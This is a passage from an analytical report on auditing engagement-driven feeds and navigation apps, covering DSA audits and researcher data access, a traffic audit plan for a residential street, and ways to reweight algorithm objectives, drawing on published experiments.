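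The choice of standard can produce a similar result. The DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, and somebody has to decide which number shows that a measure is "effective". A company allowed to choose that number will prefer a flattering one. An auditor asked to verify Mosseri's statement that more than 90% of teenagers kept their break reminders on could have confirmed it without mentioning the 1.8% adoption rate.

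A regulator could avoid much of this by specifying the measure before the audit begins, for example the share of minors' accounts that are active after midnight under the default settings. Collecting the same figure from every platform each year would also show whether things were improving. The companies would object that a common measure fits some services badly, which is a fair point about a shop or an encyclopedia, but less so about five apps that all show short videos to teenagers.

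### Researchers' access to internal data

Article 40 of the DSA lets outside researchers study systemic risks with the platforms' data. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, describes two routes. Researchers apply directly to the platform for data that is already public, such as posts anyone can read. For internal data, they need a national regulator to vet them first. They have to show that:

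- they belong to a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests;
- they have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure;
- the request is necessary and proportionate, and serves the study of systemic risks in the EU;
- they will publish the results free of charge.

The regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision, and for most of the large platforms that country is Ireland.

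The portal for these applications opened on 28 October 2025, and the legal scholar Catalina Goanta and the computer scientist Anda Iamnitchi applied with a colleague the same day. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes their request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including reports by users and internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator, but its opinion turned out to be non-binding. The Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven conditions.

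Some of the failures were formal. The team couldn't prove that they worked at universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. Other failures were substantive, such as giving too little justification for the data and time periods they requested. Goanta and Iamnitchi openly acknowledge their own mistakes, and now advise colleagues to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve the university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

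Other applicants had not got much further. The European Commission reported 49 applications by 19 May (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In a talk on 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators had still approved none of the applications for internal data (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). In nearly eleven months, the access right had therefore produced no audits of recommenders based on internal data.

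Strict vetting is reasonable because the data can reveal people's politics, health and private messages. Researchers also have to request data without knowing what exists. The law requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. When the rules were being drafted, researchers asked specifically for data on A/B tests. Those records would be among the most useful to an auditor because they could show whether a ranking change caused a harm and whether the company had foreseen it.

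Access to public data depends heavily on the platform. Bruns reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. Some platforms also ask applicants for information well beyond what the DSA requires.

Britain has the legal powers to create its own scheme, but Boutopoulou notes that the government still has to decide how to run, fund and build it. Companies can also resist a regulator's own demands for data. Meta, TikTok and X have all challenged requests from Ofcom, the British regulator, and X called the requests the most burdensome it had received from any regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*).

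### An audit plan for a navigation app

A resident of a side street has no account data to donate and no feed to record. A data protection request wouldn't help her either, because it covers only data about her, and the app's records describe the drivers.

The DSA offers one possible way to examine routing software. The European Commission has designated Google Maps as a very large platform, so the DSA's rules on risk assessments, audits and researcher access apply to it. *Doing Audits Right* (2025), a paper on sampling in DSA audits, lists an independent audit report on Google Maps among its sources. A vetted researcher could argue that heavy traffic on small streets is a systemic risk to public health or physical well-being, both of which the DSA mentions, but no regulator seems to have ruled on that argument. A town council or a residents' group would need a university to apply on its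 behalf. Waze isn't designated. The British powers cover research into online safety, which probably doesn't include road traffic. The United States seems to have no comparable right, so a town like Leonia has to collect its own evidence.

Suppose a town wants to audit an app that sends commuters down Mill Lane, a residential street beside a main road. The app minimises driving time, adjusted for each driver's preferences. The town wants to know how many more cars use the lane on weekday mornings than would if the app kept through traffic on the main road, and how much those extra cars harm the people there.

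| What the town needs to know | What it collects | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| When the app recommends the lane | Routes for 30 typical trips, requested every ten minutes from 7 to 9 a.m. | New accounts lack the habits the app has learned from real drivers |
| How many cars drive straight through | Cameras that match number plates at both ends of the lane | A parent who drops off a child may look like through traffic |
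| What residents lose | Timed exits from driveways, noise readings, a survey of randomly chosen households | The angriest households are the likeliest to answer |
| Who else is at risk | Cars passing the school at opening time, and ambulance journey times | Serious accidents are too rare to compare |
| Who gains | Measured journey times on both roads | The app's predicted saving may differ from the real one |

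The fourth row comes partly from *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025), which lists danger outside schools, blocked access to hospitals and the cost of repairing roads among the effects of rerouted traffic. The survey should include people who live on the main road, because they benefit when cars leave it.

The town should request routes for immediate departure, because routes requested for future dates, as in the study by Cornacchia and colleagues, would not reflect the accidents and roadworks that cause the worst morning traffic.

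Even with the routes and the traffic counts, it is hard to tell how much of the lane's traffic the app causes. The lane fills up when the main road is jammed, which is also when the app recommends it, and some drivers would have turned off anyway because they could see the queue. An auditor who compared jammed mornings with clear ones would wrongly attribute all the extra traffic to the app.

A better comparison uses the moments when the two roads take nearly the same time. The app recommends the lane when it is half a minute quicker but not when it is half a minute slower. A driver without an app can't perceive such a small difference. Suppose the cameras record 24 through cars per ten minutes when the main road is slightly quicker and 38 when the lane is, after allowing for the time drivers take to reach the cameras. The recommendation then adds about 14 cars per ten minutes. If the app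 recommends the lane for half of the two-hour period, it adds about 84 of the 372 through cars on a typical morning, or 23%.

That figure is an estimate for near ties, and in a bad jam more drivers may follow the app. If two apps switch at the same moment, the figure includes the effect of both. But it's much better than the before-and-after counts that most towns have relied on, and a town doesn't need the company's permission to produce it, though it should check whether the app's terms allow automated requests.

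The strongest test requires the company to stop recommending the lane to through traffic on randomly chosen mornings, much as Google alternated between versions in its ten cities. If the count typically varies by 60 cars from one morning to the next, detecting a fall of 50 cars with 80% power takes about 23 mornings with the lane recommended and 23 without, or a little over nine weeks of weekdays. During that time the town would repeat the noise readings and driveway timings, since a fall of 50 cars might make a great difference to the residents or hardly any.

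Before the first count, the town should publish the trips it will request, the streets it will compare and the result that would lead it to ask for a change. Otherwise the company can say that the town picked the worst street after seeing the numbers. The town should also send the company the plan and ask on how many trips the app recommended the lane. If the company refuses to answer, the town can publish its own estimate and invite the company to correct it.

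## Changing the objective and checking the result

Suppose the audit of Mill Lane shows that the app adds 84 cars on a typical morning, and the company agrees to act. It could add a penalty for each car to the app's objective, cap the number of cars, or leave the decision to drivers. Each choice would affect traffic differently. The table compares six kinds of repair.

| Repair | Example | Suits | How it fails |
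|---|---|---|---|
| Add the effect as a term | Count five extra minutes for each car on the lane | Harm that grows steadily and that somebody can measure | The weight is too small to change any route |
| Set a constraint | No through traffic past the school from 8 to 9 a.m. | Harm that no gain can justify | The software ignores all harm short of the limit |
| Change the signal | Rank videos by whether people would call them worth their time | A company that wants to please users but measures this badly | Few people answer surveys, and they answer for themselves |
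| Charge for the harm | A toll on the lane | Harm that many drivers or companies cause together | People who can easily pay carry on |
| Limit total use | A video app closes after an hour | Harm from the amount, not from any one item | People open another app |
| Let users choose the objective | A switch between two feeds | Harm to users who want different things | Few people touch the switch, and non-users have none |

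### The exchange rate

Anyone who adds a missing effect to an objective has to give it a weight. Nokhiz and colleagues write the new total as the operator's own cost, plus the harm to outsiders times one weight, minus the benefit to outsiders times another. The weights set how much those harms and benefits count relative to the operator's own cost.

Suppose a video service tests two changes. Change A raises sessions (visits to the app) by 0.4% and exposures to harmful videos by 3%. Change B lowers sessions by 0.2% and harmful exposures by 8%. To compare them, the service has to decide what percentage of sessions it would give up to avoid 1% of harmful exposures.

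| | Sessions | Harmful exposures | Score at a rate of 0.1 | Score at a rate of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | +0.4% | +3% | +0.10 | **+0.34** |
| Change B | −0.2% | −8% | **+0.60** | −0.04 |

At a rate of 0.1, change A gains 0.4 for sessions and loses 0.3 for exposures, while B loses 0.2 for sessions and gains 0.8 for exposures. The service would launch B at that rate and A at 0.02, although the test results are the same. The two changes tie at about 0.055. A team that refuses to set a rate for harm and compares only sessions is using a rate of zero, which favours A.

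A rate in percentages is hard to argue about, so the team should convert it into numbers of people and events. Suppose the service has 500 million sessions and 10 million harmful exposures a day. A rate of 0.1 means accepting a 0.1% loss of sessions for each 1% cut in exposures, which is five sessions lost for each exposure prevented. A rate of 0.02 means losing one session for each exposure prevented. Giving up at most one session might be reasonable to prevent exposure to a crude joke, but few people would defend that limit for a video that encourages self-harm.

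Before seeing the results, the team should write down the rate, the reasons for it and the point at which the decision would change. Otherwise somebody who wants to launch A can look for a rate that allows it. The team should also record who receives the exposures. Change A adds 300,000 a day, and a single rate would treat one each for 300,000 adults the same as 300 each for 1,000 teenagers.

### Limits, charges and switches

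Some harms should be prohibited outright rather than weighed against benefits. The New Mexico court refused to order changes to Meta's ranking, but it forbade the company to recommend teenagers' accounts to unconnected adults, however many clicks that would bring. A constraint works less well for harm that builds up gradually. A routing app allowed to send 100 cars an hour down Mill Lane will send all 100 whenever that saves each driver a few seconds.

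How well a limit on total use works depends on how it is enforced. In the Carleton experiments, young adults asked to keep to 30 minutes a day cut their use by less than half an hour. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that paid people $2.50 for each hour they gave up, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day. Paying people evidently works better than asking them, but the researchers provided the money, and a company that sells advertising has no reason to do the same.

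Charges have been used for longer on roads. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a modelling study of Changchun, China, that included time, distance and emissions in the cost of a trip and reported 5% less car use and 23% lower emissions. Nokhiz and colleagues warn that such economic remedies can put efficiency ahead of equity. A $2 toll on Mill Lane, for example, would deter a cleaner on her way to work more than a surgeon.

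Letting users choose between feeds helps only if the options are good. The usual alternative to engagement ranking is a chronological feed, which Moehring and colleagues criticise because it rewards people for posting constantly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Meta gave some users chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Moehring and colleagues would require platforms to offer at least one feed built for users' long-term benefit and to make it the default for minors. A platform that doesn't know what benefits minors would have to give them an unpersonalised feed by default.

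Asking users whether a control works isn't enough. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing made people more satisfied, and other research in which people didn't notice large effects of controls that worked.

### Ranking by long-term value

A company can also leave most of its software unchanged and change what it predicts. KGI defines long-term user value by people's considered, forward-looking preferences, and proposes inferring it from settings, surveys and deliberate actions instead of passing clicks. Since most users never answer a survey, the company trains a model on the answers it does get and uses it to predict how the other users would have answered.

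These predictions are still weak. Cunningham and colleagues drew on a workshop of 18 people from industry and universities. Five of the seven platforms represented already used surveys about individual posts. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in the answers. Some models also worked better on some subjects, such as cats, than on others, such as politics.

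Even so, a weak signal can help when a company combines it with others. Moehring and colleagues cite studies in which adding survey-based signals to engagement raised users' reported satisfaction. There is much less evidence of lasting benefits to people's lives. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes in ranking can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom move well-being or overall satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect. Long-term user value also leaves out non-users by definition.

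### Moving hostile posts down the feed

To reduce harm that reaches beyond the user, researchers have tried ranking posts by their content. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered the X feeds of American Democrats and Republicans before the 2024 election, and 1,256 people completed the study. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of the features made up about a tenth of what people saw.

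After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added more of them. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale of 0 to 100, than a comparison group with unaltered feeds. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate the improvement to reversing about three years of the national trend, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 degrees. Anger while scrolling fell by 5 points out of 100, though a survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions.

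The effect on engagement with X is less clear. The 2024 version of the study found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. *Science* published the study in 2025, and ScienceBlog reports from that version that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. Both versions are consistent with a small drop in time and likes, which the first analysis could easily have missed. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), a forerunner of the study, found less animosity and no difference in time spent, but its participants read a fixed feed once, which is a poor guide to everyday use on their own phones.

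*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five ranking methods over six months on Facebook, X and Reddit. Across all five, an index of hostility between party supporters fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. The researchers had planned to test ten outcomes, and ten independent tests with no real effects would produce at least one result this strong about 40% of the time. But all five methods reduced hostility, and by a similar amount to the X experiment, so the effect is probably real but small.

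Two of the five methods had significant effects individually. One added news from 95 outlets across the political spectrum, and the other promoted constructive posts while demoting insults and outrage. Promoting constructive posts alone had no significant effect. Across all five methods, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X.

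They also reported slightly worse experiences. The decline was largest with the added news, which was also among the most effective methods against hostility, so a platform would again have to decide how much worse an experience to accept for a given reduction in hostility. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team never did proper user testing, which might have made the feeds more pleasant. Several of its members are now building ranking software for the social network Bluesky. Testing on a live service would show whether writers adapt to a different ranking formula, which can't be tested with a browser extension.

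### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues went further and hid toxic posts altogether. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter. For six weeks, a browser extension hid posts and comments from half of them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube if a model predicted that at least three in ten readers would call the text toxic. This removed about 7% of what those people would have seen.

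Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%. People saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. Their own posts and comments became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension didn't change anything they wrote. This last result matters most for non-users and other users, because making one person's feed less toxic also reduces the toxicity of what that person writes to others.

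A hateful post can evidently attract clicks from people who would rather not have seen it, so less time on Facebook doesn't mean that people missed the toxic posts. In a separate survey of 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. People also seemed to want more money to read hateful posts than neutral ones, though not to read posts that merely contained swearing.

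In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 adults on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and found that hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. It raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points; the share in the comparison group was about 32%. Symptoms were still higher at a follow-up after twelve weeks.

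Another group had a similar amount of content hidden at random, and their mental health didn't change, so gaps in the feed did not cause the harm. The researchers suspect loneliness, because hiding quarrels among friends also hides news about those friends. The harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts by ordinary users, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit. But the evidence for a rise in loneliness comes from only about 170 people, and an earlier wave of participants showed little sign of it.

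One experiment of this size shouldn't overturn the case for moderation, especially as fewer than half of those who joined ended up in the analysis. Hateful posts also harm people who never read them, and the researchers cite evidence that reducing such posts can reduce hate crimes. They suggest labelling toxic posts and letting readers decide whether to open them, and treating friends' posts more leniently than those of celebrities and institutions. Neither suggestion has been tested in a trial yet. Still, the result gives companies a strong reason to measure more than the fall in toxic exposures before launching a filter.

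### Fuel-saving and coordinated routes

The missing effect is easier to add to routing software, because fuel use and emissions are measured in litres and grams. But a careless choice of unit can still favour routes that emit more. *Routing Around the Queue* (2026) simulated a system in which cars share reports about emissions on the roads ahead. The system cut the fleet's carbon dioxide by 3.28% in very heavy traffic, but it measured emissions per second, which favours idling cars. Suppose a car in a queue emits 0.6 grams a second for ten minutes, and a car on a clear road emits 2 grams a second for two minutes. The car in the queue emits less per second but produces 360 grams over the trip, compared with 240 for the other car. Noisy reports also made the simulated cars switch back and forth between routes.

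Citywide savings can also be small. In the Italian simulations by Cornacchia and colleagues, the services cut emissions in Rome by an average of only 3.29%, even at the levels of use that worked best. Shi and colleagues modelled six American cities in which every driver weighs carbon as well as time. Weighing carbon lowered total emissions, but in most of the cities emissions still grew faster than the population, whether or not drivers weighed it. In some cities the carbon saved was already too small to justify the drivers' extra time, and in others it was likely to become so.

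Drivers in the model increasingly chose shorter routes as the population grew, which created bottlenecks. Widening 0.46% of the model's road links cut emissions by 3% and travel time by 28%. The real reductions would probably be smaller, because the number of trips in the model depends on population, not on road speed. Real drivers would make extra trips on the wider roads, and the people living beside those roads would bear the added traffic.

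Coordinated routing tries to reduce total delay directly. Shi and colleagues report that routing for the common good cut time lost to congestion by 15 to 30% in simulations by Çolak and colleagues. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) compared a coordinated system with one that gave each car its own shortest path in a simulation of New York. Coordination eased the worst jams and spread traffic more evenly across the network. Google's ten-city trial, the main evidence from real roads, found much smaller gains, but it rerouted very few trips.

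Drivers don't always follow instructions, so *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) first calculates the best traffic pattern for drivers as a group and then uses past behaviour to estimate who will follow which advice. This makes the plan more realistic, but its objective still covers only drivers. Spreading traffic evenly helps them but may harm people on streets that used to be quiet. An operator can protect those people by limiting traffic on each street to what its residents can tolerate, which may be far fewer cars than would physically fit.

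### What a better objective costs the company

A company that fixes its objective when its rivals don't may lose users to them. In the 2025 toxicity experiment, people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, a 22% rise, and most of the extra time went to other social media. The company that cleans up its feed would lose advertising revenue, and part of the benefit would go to people who don't use its service.

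When a platform gives up engagement ranking altogether, people use it substantially less, and the drop persists. Cunningham and colleagues report that a roughly chronological feed cut time on Facebook by 3% after ten days in one experiment, and that time was still falling when the experiment ended. In the 2020 experiments, the loss averaged 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 study found that they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users.

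Narrower changes have worked much better. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-like, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising above the comparison group's. Facebook ran the reverse test, removing some quality measures, including those against clickbait, from one group's ranking. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. A company that judged either change by the usual test of one or two weeks would probably have made the wrong choice.

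The YouTube figures come from the company, and companies are more likely to publicise changes that worked. Facebook's come from internal documents, so this bias is less of a concern. The evidence suggests that a company can remove material its users regret without much lasting harm to its business, but would lose many of them if it stopped predicting what they like. The results of the toxicity experiments fall between these two, and six weeks was too short to show whether people would have come back.

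The same recovery is likely only for some harms. Clickbait annoys the person who clicks on it, so a feed with less of it may eventually keep more users. A driver whom an app keeps off Mill Lane gains nothing from the residents' quiet, and a longer test wouldn't change that. A company can sometimes recover what it loses by reducing harm to users, but reducing harm to non-users will more often require a rule that binds every competitor. Some harms to users may need such a rule too, since the students would have paid to have TikTok switched off for everybody but not to quit on their own.

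### Checking the repair

Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms keep a holdout group on the old version for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. A year would have been long enough to see YouTube's recovery, though perhaps not Facebook's decline. Where possible, the company should also switch everyone in a school or city together, so that the change doesn't affect the holdout group.

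The operator should also choose some measures that its own software doesn't record. KGI suggests outside surveys of whether people regret their time on a platform or feel a loss of control. For a filter on toxic posts, the 2026 experiment shows the value of giving users a standard questionnaire on anxiety and depression, and of including a second comparison group whose filter removes the same amount of harmless material instead.

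An accurate total can still mislead. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which people shared fewer toxic posts, mainly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind and only partly because they became less likely to share toxic ones. An operator who reports only the total could present a drop in use as an improvement in users' behaviour. Also reporting toxic shares per thousand posts viewed would separate the two.

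Finally, someone has to check whether the harm has moved elsewhere. Suppose a video app stops recommending new videos to teenagers at 11 p.m., and their use of the app after midnight falls by 20 minutes. If they spend 15 of those minutes in other apps, they gain at most five minutes of sleep. The company's own records don't include time spent in other apps, so it would need volunteers to share their phones' screen-time logs.

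On Mill Lane, a successful repair might cut the morning's through traffic from 372 cars to 288. But if 60 of those 84 cars now use Oak Road, which passes a primary school, the town has removed only 24 cars from its side streets and may have put more children at risk. The town should count the cars on Oak Road before the company changes anything, so that it can tell how many the change added.
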